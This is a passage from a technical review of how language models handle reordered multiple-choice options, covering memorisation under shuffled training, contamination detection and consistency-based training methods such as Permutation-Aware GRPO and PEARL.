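A mask removes the order of the options even when that order carries meaning, as in a list of steps where the question asks which one is out of place. Using a mask also requires access to the network's internals, which rules out most commercial services, and networks that don't use standard attention need their own version. Shuffling and averaging don't have these two requirements, but like masks, they can break options that refer to each other.

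## What can a model memorise when the order keeps changing?

Shuffling makes an option's position useless as a clue, but a model that sees the same questions in several epochs can still memorise the answers. It can store the correct letter for each order it saw, or the text of the correct answer to each question. It can also learn a cue that marks the correct option in any order, such as its length. Of these, only memorised letters make its answers depend on the order, so an ordinary reordering test can't detect the other two.

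| What the model learns | Example | Training question in a new order | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter for each order seen | "D" when the list runs Mars, Earth, Venus, Mercury | Often wrong | Compare seen and unseen orders of the same training questions |
| The answer text for each question | "Mercury" for the planet question | Right | Change the question so that another option is correct, or take the key away |
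| A cue in the options | "The longest option is usually right" | As accurate as before | Hide the question, or edit the options to remove the cue |

Remembering that Mercury orbits closest to the Sun isn't a problem in itself, since a model that knows astronomy remembers it too. But when asked instead which of the four planets orbits farthest from the Sun, a model that knows their order picks Mars, while one that has only linked "Mercury" to similar wording still picks Mercury.

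Memorising letters and answer texts helps a model only with questions from its training data. It can inflate benchmark scores when test questions leak into that data, and most research on this kind of memorisation studies such leaks. It may also explain part of the out-of-domain loss that Liu and colleagues found after repeated epochs.

### Counting what a model has to store

Suppose a model memorises 1,000 four-option questions as a lookup table. If the order never changes, it needs 1,000 letters, one per question. If the order does change, the correct letter depends on it, and a complete table needs 24 × 1,000 = 24,000 entries. Four random draws show an average of

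24 × [1 − (23/24)⁴] = 3.76

different orders of a question, so after four epochs the model has seen about 3,760 of these entries. Remembering the answer texts takes 1,000 entries however often the order changes.

The next table shows how such a model would score on its own training questions if it guessed at random when it had no entry for an order.

| What the model has stored | Entries | Accuracy on orders seen | Average accuracy, all 24 orders | Worst-case accuracy |
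|---|---|---|---|---|
| One letter per question, after fixed-order training | 1,000 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| One letter per order seen, after four random draws | about 3,760 | 100% | 36.7% | about 0% |
| One letter for every order | 24,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One answer text per question | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the model answers correctly in the 3.76 orders it was trained on and in a quarter of the other 20.24, which gives 8.82 out of 24. Covering all 24 orders of a question takes about 91 random draws on average, so few developers will train a model long enough for it to memorise the answer in every order.

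A model that has memorised the text of each correct answer passes every reordering test. Wherever that text appears among the options, the model returns the letter beside it. Its flip rate is zero and its worst-case accuracy is 100%, even if it has learned nothing else about the subject.

Neural networks don't store separate entries, so the counts are only a rough guide to what training will produce. They suggest that shuffling pushes a model from memorising answer letters towards memorising answer texts. In four epochs, the model gets four chances to link a question to its answer text but usually only one to link a particular order to its letter. A model with weak symbol binding may still learn the letters more easily, because remembering the text helps little if the model can't find the letter next to it.

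### Looking for memory of an exact order

A model can remember the exact order of a list it has seen repeatedly. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses this to detect leaked benchmarks. Their program computes the probability that a model gives to the whole text of a question and its four options, in each of the 24 possible orders. If the published order is the most probable, the program flags the question as part of the training data.

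To check the method, Ni and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on 500 MMLU questions and Qwen2 7B on 500 questions from CMMLU, a similar benchmark in Chinese. They kept the options in one order, then ran the program on these questions and on 500 others from each benchmark. The table gives the share of questions flagged. The figures for the other questions follow from the precision and recall they report.

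| Epochs | Llama 2, trained questions | Llama 2, other questions | Qwen2, trained questions | Qwen2, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 20% | 26% | 6% |
| 3 | 93% | 18% | 82% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 15% | 100% | 5% |

By chance, a model would give the published order the highest probability for one question in 24, or about 4%. Qwen2 is close to that rate on the questions it had not trained on, but Llama 2 is well above it. When an MMLU question lists its options in a natural order, such as numbers from smallest to largest, the published order may be the most probable because it reads better than the other 23. Llama 2 may also have seen some of these questions in its original training.

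Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, with more control over what the models had already learned. They picked 600 questions that a model answered wrongly and to whose text it assigned a relatively low probability, then trained it on 300 of them for ten epochs. They did this with four models on both MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The permutation test reached F1 scores between 78 and 96. (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100, and flagging every question would score 67 here.) A version that needs less computation, because it compares pairs of options instead of full lists, scored between 83 and 97.

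Both experiments trained models on a single option order and measured the probability of the text, not which answer the model chose. A model that remembers a list of options may still answer incorrectly. Hidayat and colleagues also ran a different detector on the full MMLU, checking whether a model could reproduce a question's options. Of the questions flagged for each model, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 51.2% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 64.1%.

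The permutation test may also miss memorised letters in a fine-tuned model. If the loss covers only the answer, as it should in shuffled training, the model never learns to predict the option list, so no order has to become more probable. For cases where the order the model had seen was unknown, Ni and colleagues looked for a single order with an unusually high probability. With their best setting for Llama 2, this classified 51% of the questions correctly after one epoch, about the same as guessing, and 80% after ten. Shuffling makes detection harder still, because a model trained on four orders would have four slightly raised probabilities instead of one clear outlier.

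*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) looked for this memory in the models' answers. The researchers gave eight models images to classify, with the class names either in the dataset's own order or in one of three random orders. Across 24 comparisons, accuracy in the original order minus the shuffled average ranged from −0.9 to +1.3 percentage points, with a mean of 0.05. The researchers take this to rule out memorisation, but it is evidence only against memory tied to the original order, because a model that had memorised the correct class name for each image would get the same result.

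Researchers could test directly for memorised permutations by training a model on a few randomly chosen orders of each question, then comparing its accuracy on those orders with its accuracy on the rest. The random choice matters because some orders may be easier for other reasons, such as the preference for certain positions that Khan and L found with identical options. It is plausible that models memorise the permutations themselves, but there appears to be no published experiment of this kind on a model trained with several orders.

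### Questions with the answer flipped

The simplest way to detect whether a model has memorised an answer's text is to change the question so that the text becomes wrong. WinoGrande suits this test because its gap-filling questions come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers. For example, a pair of this type could start with "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large", where the answer is "trophy". The second question would replace "large" with "small", which changes the answer to "suitcase".

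Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used these pairs in *Hubble*, a set of open language models built for research on memorisation. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted test questions into the training text between 0 and 256 times each. For WinoGrande, they inserted only one question from each pair, then tested the models on the other.

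The models were less accurate on these partner questions than on questions unrelated to anything they had seen. If training had taught them nothing, the two scores should have been about equal. The lower score suggests the models were giving the memorised answer where it no longer applied. Reordering the options would not have revealed this, because the models could still give "trophy" as the memorised answer wherever it appeared in the list.

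Wei and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase MMLU questions, with a new version for every copy, and inserted the paraphrases in place of the originals. The resulting models scored no better than chance on the original questions. That could mean the memory depended on exact wording, but these models had little ability to begin with. A Hubble model with 8 billion parameters and the same amount of training text scored only 28.0% on MMLU.

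Stronger models can still use memorised answers after much larger changes in wording. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on a French translation of the MMLU test questions, and its accuracy on the English originals rose from 63.8% to 79.2%. Rewording alone is therefore not a reliable test for memorised answers. Changing a question so that its correct answer flips is a better test, because a model can't get it right by recalling the old answer.

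None of these experiments used shuffled fine-tuning. They show what models can memorise when they train on test questions, but not how often shuffled training leads to the same result.

### Wrong options taken from other questions

Yao and colleagues also devised a test called "choice confusion". They replace the wrong options of each question with the correct answers to other questions, then shuffle the list. The options for the planet question might become Mercury, iron, Canberra and argon. This is easier for a model that understands the question, because most of the wrong options are absurd. But merely having memorised which texts are correct answers no longer helps a model choose, because all four options are correct answers to some question.

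The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, before and after training on each benchmark's English test questions.

| Benchmark | Before training, original options | Before training, swapped options | After training, original options | After training, swapped options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 90.1% | 98.0% | 81.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.8% | 73.6% | 91.6% | 31.7% |
| MathQA (arithmetic word problems) | 42.0% | 55.6% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

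On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, swapping in new option lists raised the model's score before it had trained on the test questions and lowered it afterwards. Part of that drop may come from the model having memorised the answer letters, since the new lists also changed the order of the options. A control that only shuffled the original options would separate the effect of the new order from that of the new text.

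On MathQA, the trained model had clearly memorised answers, since its accuracy had risen from 42.0% to 97.8%, yet the swap did not affect it. Yao and colleagues suggest that numbers are hard to remember as correct answers without the question they belong to. A model that has linked each number to its question can ignore the other three options, even though they are correct answers to other questions. Choice confusion can therefore miss a model that has memorised which text belongs to which question, although it detects one that has memorised only the correct texts.

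A small gain from the swap doesn't prove memorisation either. Phi-2's accuracy rose only from 23.8% to 25.0%, which led Yao and colleagues to suspect that it had trained on MMLU. Both scores are about what random guessing would give, so a problem with the question format seems more likely than memorised answers.

### Replacing the key with "none of the other options"

A third approach removes the text of the correct answer. Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models on Out-of-Distribution Logical Reasoning Tasks*, made new versions of three sets of logic questions and called them ReClor-plus, LogiQA-plus and LogiQAv2-plus. In one version they shuffled the options, in another they replaced the correct answer with "none of the other options are correct", and in a third they did both. In the last two, a model that relies on a memorised answer will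 no longer find it among the options.

The scores below are for ReClor, which comes from admission tests for law and business schools. All three models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but they show how to interpret such a test.

| Model | Original | Shuffled | Key replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 84.1% | 14.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned on logic questions | 71.0% | 65.6% | 13.8% |
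| AMR-LE, fine-tuned on logic questions | 97.0% | 97.0% | 29.0% |

Shuffling the options barely affects these models, while replacing the correct option lowers their accuracy to near or below the 25% expected from guessing. That drop doesn't necessarily mean they memorised the answers. AMR-LE scores each option without seeing the others, which explains why shuffling has so little effect. It also can't check whether the other options are wrong, so it would probably do badly on the replacement option even if it had memorised nothing.

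GPT-4's fall has other possible causes. According to Bao and colleagues, LogiQAv2 came out too late to be in GPT-4's training data, yet the model scored only 17.3% on it when "none of the other options" replaced the correct answer, compared with 52.3% on the original questions. If those questions were new to GPT-4, memorised answers can't explain the fall. The model may have avoided "none of the other options", or found it hard to reject three plausible options. Researchers who use this test therefore need to run it on unseen questions too, because only the difference between the two falls would point to memorisation.

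Bao and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on training sets of equal size, in which the share of questions with both shuffled options and a replaced key ranged from 0% to 50%.

| Test questions | LogiQA, 0% changed | LogiQA, 50% changed | LogiQAv2, 0% changed | LogiQAv2, 50% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.1% | 4.3% | 19.1% | 35.4% |
| Shuffled | 34.9% | 5.4% | 21.2% | 21.0% |
| Key replaced | 28.4% | 67.3% | 36.6% | 76.9% |
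| Shuffled and key replaced | 22.7% | 65.6% | 15.5% | 79.2% |

They report that changing half of LogiQAv2 improved performance on all four kinds of test question, and conclude that a large training set with many changed questions makes a model more robust. However, the score on shuffled questions did not improve, and a much simpler explanation fits the large gains. The correct answer to the changed questions was always "none of the other options are correct", so the model could learn to choose that phrase whenever it appeared, which requires no logic and works in any order. On LogiQA, the model did much better when the phrase was present and fell to about 5% when it was absent, which is what we would expect if it had learned little else. To rule this out, the training and test sets would need questions in which the phrase appears but is wrong.

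### Cues that survive shuffling

The stock phrase is an extreme case of a cue in the option texts, and length is a subtler one. If the correct answer is the longest option in 40% of four-option questions, a model that always picks the longest option scores 40% however the options are ordered, compared with 25% for guessing.

Hiding the question shows how much such cues help a model. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's training set, or on half the test questions if there was no training set, and tested it on held-out questions.

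| Benchmark | Random guessing | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |

Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU questions from four options to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong options. Models' accuracy when shown only the options rose slightly, even though having more options should have made guessing harder.

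The model learned many of these cues during fine-tuning. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the options without fine-tuning it, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 41% after fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes a model on shuffled questions with the same cues could accidentally teach it those cues, and couldn't tell from an accuracy gain on similar test questions whether it had learned the subject or the cues.

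Researchers should also shuffle the options when they hide the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) points out that a model favouring one position will beat chance in a single order if the correct answer is often in that position. Testing several orders separates this preference from the use of cues in the option texts.

A high score without the question shows that the cues exist, but not that a model uses them when it can read the question, as Chandak and colleagues say of their own results. A model might also succeed without the question for reasons other than a shallow cue, such as rejecting an option because it is false. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared 12 models with and without the question. Letting them reason before answering raised accuracy in 27 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when they had the question,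 but in only 15 when they had the options alone. Their written reasoning used superficial shortcuts only some of the time, and the researchers argue that success without the question isn't always a flaw.

There is better evidence that models draw on the options when they also see the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown's *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) varied whether models saw any options and whether they reasoned before or after seeing them. Large models that could reason after seeing the options did much better than when they answered in free text, which Raman et al. attribute to information in the options. Some of that information is legitimate, such as what kind of answer is expected. To find out whether a particular cue such as length matters, researchers would have to change it while keeping the question and the correct answer the same, for example by padding the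 wrong options.

### Did shuffling protect the DMind benchmark?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a strong claim for shuffling in *DMind Benchmark*, a test of 3,543 questions about blockchain technology and its applications. The questions are public, so the researchers tested whether a developer could raise a model's score by training on them. They fine-tuned three models on question-answer pairs from the complete benchmark.

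| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 65.94 | 66.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.89 | 69.78 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 68.33 | 69.15 | 0.82 |

Huang and colleagues say these small gains confirm the value of shuffling the options, which keeps models from using position as a shortcut. They also conclude that memorising the answers isn't enough for a high score.

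Shuffling can explain only part of this. If the training answers were letters and the test put the options in a new order, memorising the letters would help little. But a developer who wanted to cheat could train on the answer texts instead, which would identify the right option in any order. If the training answers already included the texts, shuffling doesn't explain why the models failed to benefit from them.

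Yao and colleagues show how much a model can gain from memorised answers. Their trained models scored between 92% and 98% on the original benchmarks. On MathQA, Llama 3 8B still scored 98% after the researchers shuffled the options and replaced all the wrong ones. A model can therefore use memorisation to score highly even on a shuffled test.

Weak training is a simpler explanation for the DMind result. Yao and colleagues adjusted all the weights of their models, with the stated aim of making them memorise the questions, while Huang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation with a rank of 8. This method trains only small additions to the model, but even these can hold the answers. The answer to a four-option question takes two bits to record, so about 3,200 questions need some 800 bytes, while a rank-8 addition to a single 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 80,000 adjustable numbers. The training more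 likely failed to store the answers. Hidayat and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation and found clear traces of memorised questions, but they trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of up to 0.0005, compared with four epochs at 0.0001 for DMind.

The overall score could also understate memorisation, because 341 of the questions are open-ended and another model grades the answers. In the paper's separate test of AI agents, the overall score is the plain average of the objective and open-ended parts. If the same is true here, and the open-ended scores did not change, an overall gain of 0.91 would mean a gain of 1.8 points on the objective questions, still far less than successful memorisation would produce.

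The main text gives neither the training loss nor a fixed-order control, so readers can't tell whether shuffling or weak training explains the result. If the loss on the training answers stayed high, the models never memorised them, and the order of the options made little difference. If the same training raised scores sharply when the options stayed in a fixed order but not when they were shuffled, that would support the claim about positional shortcuts, but it wouldn't show that the benchmark resists memorisation of the answer texts.

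## Does it help to penalise answers that change with the order?

In shuffled training, two orders of one question are two separate training examples. The loss depends on the probability of the correct answer in each order, but it has no term that compares them. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 in both orders, and another gives it 0.9 in the first and 0.278 in the second. Both have an average loss of 0.693 nats, although the second model is far less stable.

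A consistency term adds the missing comparison. For two orders π₁ and π₂ of a question x with key g, a generic version is

L = ½ [−ln p(g | x, π₁) − ln p(g | x, π₂)] + λ · ½ Σ [(p₁(o) − p̄(o))² + (p₂(o) − p̄(o))²].

The sum is over the options o, where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities of an option's text in the two orders and p̄(o) is their mean. The penalty has weight λ. In the example, before weighting, the key adds nothing to the penalty for the first model and 0.097 for the second.

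The penalty doesn't depend on which option is correct. It is zero for a model that always picks Venus with the same probability, and for one that gives every option a probability of 1/K. In the earlier example with Mercury and Venus, the model was right in one of two orders. The penalty alone would pull Mercury's probabilities towards their mean of 0.35, making the model stable but wrong in both orders. The first part of the loss has to prevent this by raising the probability of the correct option.

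### What the penalty adds to shuffling

The best-controlled test of such a penalty comes from a related task. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, trained language models to score several texts in one prompt, such as 20 passages that might answer a search query. Their loss combines two parts:

- the squared error between the model's scores in one order and a set of target scores, which the untrained model supplied
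- the variance of each text's score across two random orders, multiplied by a weight.

Without the first part, they report, the model collapses into a scorer that is consistent but ignores relevance.

They compared this training with two alternatives, using Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often two texts swap places in the ranking when the prompt lists the texts in a different order. (The paper reports this as an index based on Kendall's rank correlation, which equals the share of swapped pairs when there are no ties.)

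| Training | Search results | Passages for answering a question | Candidate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 20.9% | 15.9% | 33.3% |
| Two shuffled copies, no penalty | 12.9% | 14.8% | 22.3% |
| Two shuffled copies, with penalty | 8.3% | 9.6% | 20.1% |

The second row is a baseline that uses plain shuffling and roughly the same compute, because the model processes two copies in each step with or without the penalty. Shuffling alone achieved 63% of the full reduction on search results, 17% on passages for answering a question and 83% on candidate responses, so the penalty's value depends heavily on the task. On search results, the penalty's extra 4.6 points are well above the variation between the three training runs, and ranking quality did not fall.

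Frohmann and colleagues tried six weights for the penalty, while the shuffled baseline used fixed settings. They chose the weight by ranking quality, not stability, so the extra tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. Using eight copies instead of two quadrupled the computation needed for training and brought no clear gain.

The added stability carried over to some changes but not others. When the researchers replaced one of 100 candidate passages, 3.1% of the remaining pairs swapped places in the more stable model's ranking, compared with 9.9% for the model trained on one order. But the more stable model's scores still changed when the researchers renamed the markers in front of the passages, for example with Roman numerals. A separate penalty for score changes caused by renaming made the scores less sensitive to the markers. This suggests that, for multiple-choice questions, penalising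 answers that change with the order might not remove a preference for certain letters.

*Zuse* (Imam, 2026) describes a family of three decision models for 27 European languages, trained with cross-entropy and a consistency term that penalises disagreement between a model's answers to a question and to a copy with shuffled options. Imam does not disclose the loss weights, schedules or training data. The paper's comparisons of training choices use single runs that may also differ in undisclosed settings, so they don't show whether the penalty improves on plain shuffling at equal compute.

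### Permutation-Aware GRPO

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers doesn't directly provide a probability for each option, so a penalty on those probabilities is hard to apply. Zheng and colleagues instead reward the finished answers through reinforcement learning. Their method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program gives each a reward. The advantage of an answer is

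advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing about which was better.

This causes a problem when each order of a question forms its own group. Suppose the model answers a question twice in each of two orders, and gets both answers right in the first order and both wrong in the second. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1.

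| Answer | Correctness reward | Advantage, one group per order | Advantage, one group for both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order, sample 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| First order, sample 2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Second order, sample 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second order, sample 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If a model earns a reward of +1 for every answer in one order and −1 for every answer in the other, it is as order-sensitive as it could be. Standard GRPO still gives no signal, because it compares answers within each order, where the rewards are identical. Permutation-Aware GRPO compares answers across both orders, so the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are +1 and −1. For a four-option question, its group contains eight answers in each of five orders (the four cyclic shifts and the reversed list), or 40 in total. For a choice between two texts, the group contains eight answers in each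 of the two orders.

The second change is a consistency reward. For four-option questions, the program maps each letter back to the text of the option and finds the most frequent choice among the 40 answers. Answers that match it earn +1 and the others −1. If two choices tie for first, every answer earns −1. For two-option questions, the program pairs the answers from the two orders and gives both +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. It multiplies this reward by a weight λ, normally 1, and adds it to the correctness reward and two small rewards for length and format.

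In the example above, the consistency reward can't replace the shared baseline. If both wrong answers choose the same text, all four answers earn −1 for consistency, so the advantages in both columns stay the same.

The reward also favours a wrong answer when that answer is the most common one. Suppose 24 of the 40 answers choose Venus and 16 choose Mercury, the key. Leaving out length and format, the total rewards are:

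| Choice | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury (right, less common) | +0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Venus (wrong, most common) | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |

At the usual setting the two rewards cancel, so training doesn't push the model towards either answer. At λ = 2, it pushes the model towards Venus. Zheng and colleagues tested these three weights with Llama 3.1 8B. Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by 0.3 to 1.5 points, as one would expect if the reward sometimes strengthens popular mistakes.

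### Results on seven benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues compared their method with ordinary GRPO, using the same amount of training compute for both. The GRPO baseline trained on the same kind of reordered questions but treated each order as a separate prompt. In the first four benchmarks below, the model picks the better of two responses. The other three use four-option questions, and one of them, GPQA, covers graduate-level science.

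The table reports consistency. For pairs of responses, consistency is the share of pairs for which the model makes the same choice in both orders. For four-option questions, it is the average share of orders that produce the most frequent answer, which Robinson and colleagues used to measure symbol binding.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B, permutation-aware | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, permutation-aware | Qwen3-32B, GRPO | Qwen3-32B, permutation-aware |
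|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80.6% | 88.0% | 82.5% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| JudgeBench | 56.1% | 58.3% | 62.6% | 70.0% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| PreferenceBench | 85.1% | 87.2% | 77.3% | 89.6% | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| RewardBench | 76.9% | 82.7% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 92.1% |
| GPQA | 55.6% | 57.2% | 63.2% | 72.4% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 92.1% | 92.9% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
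| TinyMMLU | 77.9% | 81.9% | 83.7% | 88.6% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

Consistency rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 3.4 points for Llama, 5.7 for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 for Qwen3-32B. The results are averages of three training runs, but the paper doesn't give the spread between runs, so the smallest differences may be noise. Accuracy was higher than with GRPO in 19 of the 21 comparisons.

A third measure, "consistent accuracy", rose in 20 of the 21. For pairs of responses, the model must choose correctly in both orders. For four-option questions, only its most frequent answer has to be correct, so the measure isn't worst-case accuracy. Qwen3-8B's consistent accuracy on GPQA rose from 43.8% to 56.7%.

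Some of the figures conflict. When each pair is shown in two orders, accuracy can't exceed consistent accuracy plus half the share of pairs on which the model's choice changes. For the permutation-aware Llama model on JudgeBench, that limit is 32.4% + 41.7%/2 = 53.3%, but the paper reports an accuracy of 57.1%. At least one of these numbers is wrong or is defined differently.

The paper's main table also makes the total effect of training look larger than it is. For Llama, it compares trained models that reason before they answer with an untrained model that answers directly. A separate test of the untrained model with reasoning makes it possible to divide up the gain. These are averages over the seven benchmarks:

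| Llama 3.1 8B | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answers | 43.6% | 52.9% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| GRPO on reordered questions | 74.9% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with the consistency reward | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| GRPO with the shared baseline | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| Both changes (Permutation-Aware GRPO) | 78.3% | 68.7% |

Prompting for reasoning accounts for 23.1 points of the 34.7-point rise in consistency, ordinary GRPO for 8.2 and the permutation-aware changes for 3.4. Combining the two changes gave a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. The consistency reward on its own lowered accuracy on five of the seven benchmarks, though usually by half a point or less. No GRPO run kept the options in a fixed order, so the 8.2 points combine the effects of reinforcement learning and shuffling.

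The choice of training questions probably made the method look more effective than it would be on an ordinary dataset. Zheng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each candidate question with the options in different orders, then kept only the questions on which its answers were inconsistent. These questions give the strongest training signal. In an unfiltered set, the model would give the same answer to many questions in every order, leaving little for the consistency reward to correct.

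### Changing only the letters or only the order

Ordinary shuffling gives an option a new position and a new letter at the same time. Zheng and colleagues also tested each change alone, on the trained Llama model but not the untrained one. In the label-only test, the texts stay in place while the letters rotate. In the order-only test, each letter moves with its text, so a list might begin with C.

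| Benchmark | Consistency, letters only | Consistency, order only | Consistency, ordinary shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| JudgeBench | 79.0% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8% | 66.9% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| GPQA | 67.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 95.6% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| TinyMMLU | 83.8% | 80.5% | 81.9% |

On six of the seven benchmarks, the model was less consistent when the order changed than when the letters did. The effect of training can also be specific to the change it uses. On PreferenceBench, consistency was at least 20 points lower for either change alone than for the combined change used in training. On GPQA, rotating the letters gave higher consistency than ordinary shuffling, but accuracy was only 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

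### Penalising wrong pairs of letter and text

An older method tries to stabilise answers without comparing orders at all. Xue and colleagues, who traced selection bias to weak symbol binding, trained models to return both the letter and the text of the correct option, with extra weight on the letter. They then added wrong pairs to the training data by combining the text of an incorrect option with a random letter. The loss on such a pair is

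max(0, ℓ − ln λ),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the pair, and λ here is a probability threshold. The loss is zero once the model considers the pair sufficiently unlikely.

After ordinary fine-tuning on letters, moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter shifted Llama 2 7B's accuracy by 7.7 points, averaged over the four letters. With the new method, the shift was 2.7 points. But the share of option orders that produced the model's most frequent answer to a question rose only from 78.9% to 80.8%, and from 80.5% to 81.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The method mostly removed a general preference for certain letters and left much of the instability on individual questions.

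None of the four training methods in that comparison used shuffled options. The new method also had more training, because it started from a model that had already been through one of the other kinds of fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues later ran it with the same budget as their own method. Llama 3.1 8B's consistency on TinyMMLU was 68.9% before training, 69.1% after this method, and 77.9% after GRPO on reordered questions.

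### Training on the hardest orders

Random shuffling gives easy and difficult orders the same weight, although a model that already answers well in most orders has little left to learn from those orders. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the language model on difficult orders of in-context examples, the worked examples in a prompt. A second, smaller network picks an order that raises the language model's loss, and the language model then trains to lower its loss on that order. The two networks improve in turn, and the developer discards the smaller one after training.

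This method minimises the loss in the worst order and has no consistency term, so it can't reward a model for giving the same wrong answer in every order. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others, scoring most outputs by their overlap with a reference text.

| Training | Two examples, average | Two examples, worst order | Four examples, average | Four examples, worst order |
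|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.3 | 49.4 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Random shuffling | 57.5 | 48.6 | 57.7 | 31.8 |
| PEARL | 62.9 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

With four examples in the worst order, PEARL scored 7.8 points higher than random shuffling. It improved overall performance more than stability. The average score rose by 5.4 points, while the gap between the average and worst scores narrowed by only 2.4 points, from 25.9 to 23.5.

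Comparing PEARL with a shuffled baseline is useful, but it doesn't show that PEARL does better with the same amount of computation. PEARL also has to train the second network, which can take several updates for each update of the language model, so it would use more computation than shuffling even with the same number of language-model updates.

### When shuffling makes answers more consistent but less accurate

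Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Order Fairness* that shuffled fine-tuning can teach a model to be consistently wrong. They reordered retrieved documents or in-context examples, not answer options. For each of five datasets, they fine-tuned three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on 2,000 questions, with the documents or examples in either one order or eight. Training on eight orders raised consistency in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but lowered accuracy in 14. For Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension dataset, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 58.1% and consistency also fell.

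The amount of training could explain the loss of accuracy. Both versions trained for three epochs, so the model with eight orders saw each question 24 times and the other saw it three times. Liu and colleagues' fixed-order control showed that repeating questions can lower accuracy on new datasets whether or not the order changes. To show that shuffling was responsible, Chu and colleagues would need a model that saw each question 24 times in the same order.

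Their own method, Dual Group Advantage Optimization, first fine-tunes a model on half of the shuffled data and then uses reinforcement learning on the other half. A right answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one 0. The advantage before rescaling is

A = α(m − b) + (1 − α)(r − m),

where m is the mean reward for the question over its eight orders and b is the mean over the whole batch. Chu and colleagues describe the first term as a reward for stability and the second as a reward for accuracy. In their main experiments they set α to 0.5, which gives

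A = ½(r − b).

At this setting, the question's own mean cancels out, so the method compares each answer with the whole batch. Nothing in the formula depends on the other orderings of that question's options.

The method raised accuracy in all 15 combinations and consistency in 14, compared with fine-tuning on one order. Those gains may come from the initial fine-tuning on shuffled data, or from the batch-wide baseline, which still gives a signal when every answer to a question earns the same reward. They can't come from an explicit comparison between orders. The shuffled baseline used the same data but less compute, since reinforcement learning also has to generate answers during training.

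With other values of α, the formula does compare answers across orders. At α = 0, it compares each answer only with answers to the same question in other orders, much like the shared baseline of Zheng and colleagues. For Llama 3.2 3B, this gave higher consistency than standard GRPO, by 1.0 point on SQuAD v2 and 0.6 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Zheng and colleagues found a similar average gain of 1.3 points from their shared baseline.

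When α is above 0.5, the formula favours answers to questions that the model gets right in many orders. On SearchQA, a question-answering dataset with retrieved documents, raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 increased consistency from 84.7% to 87.5% but lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 59.8%.

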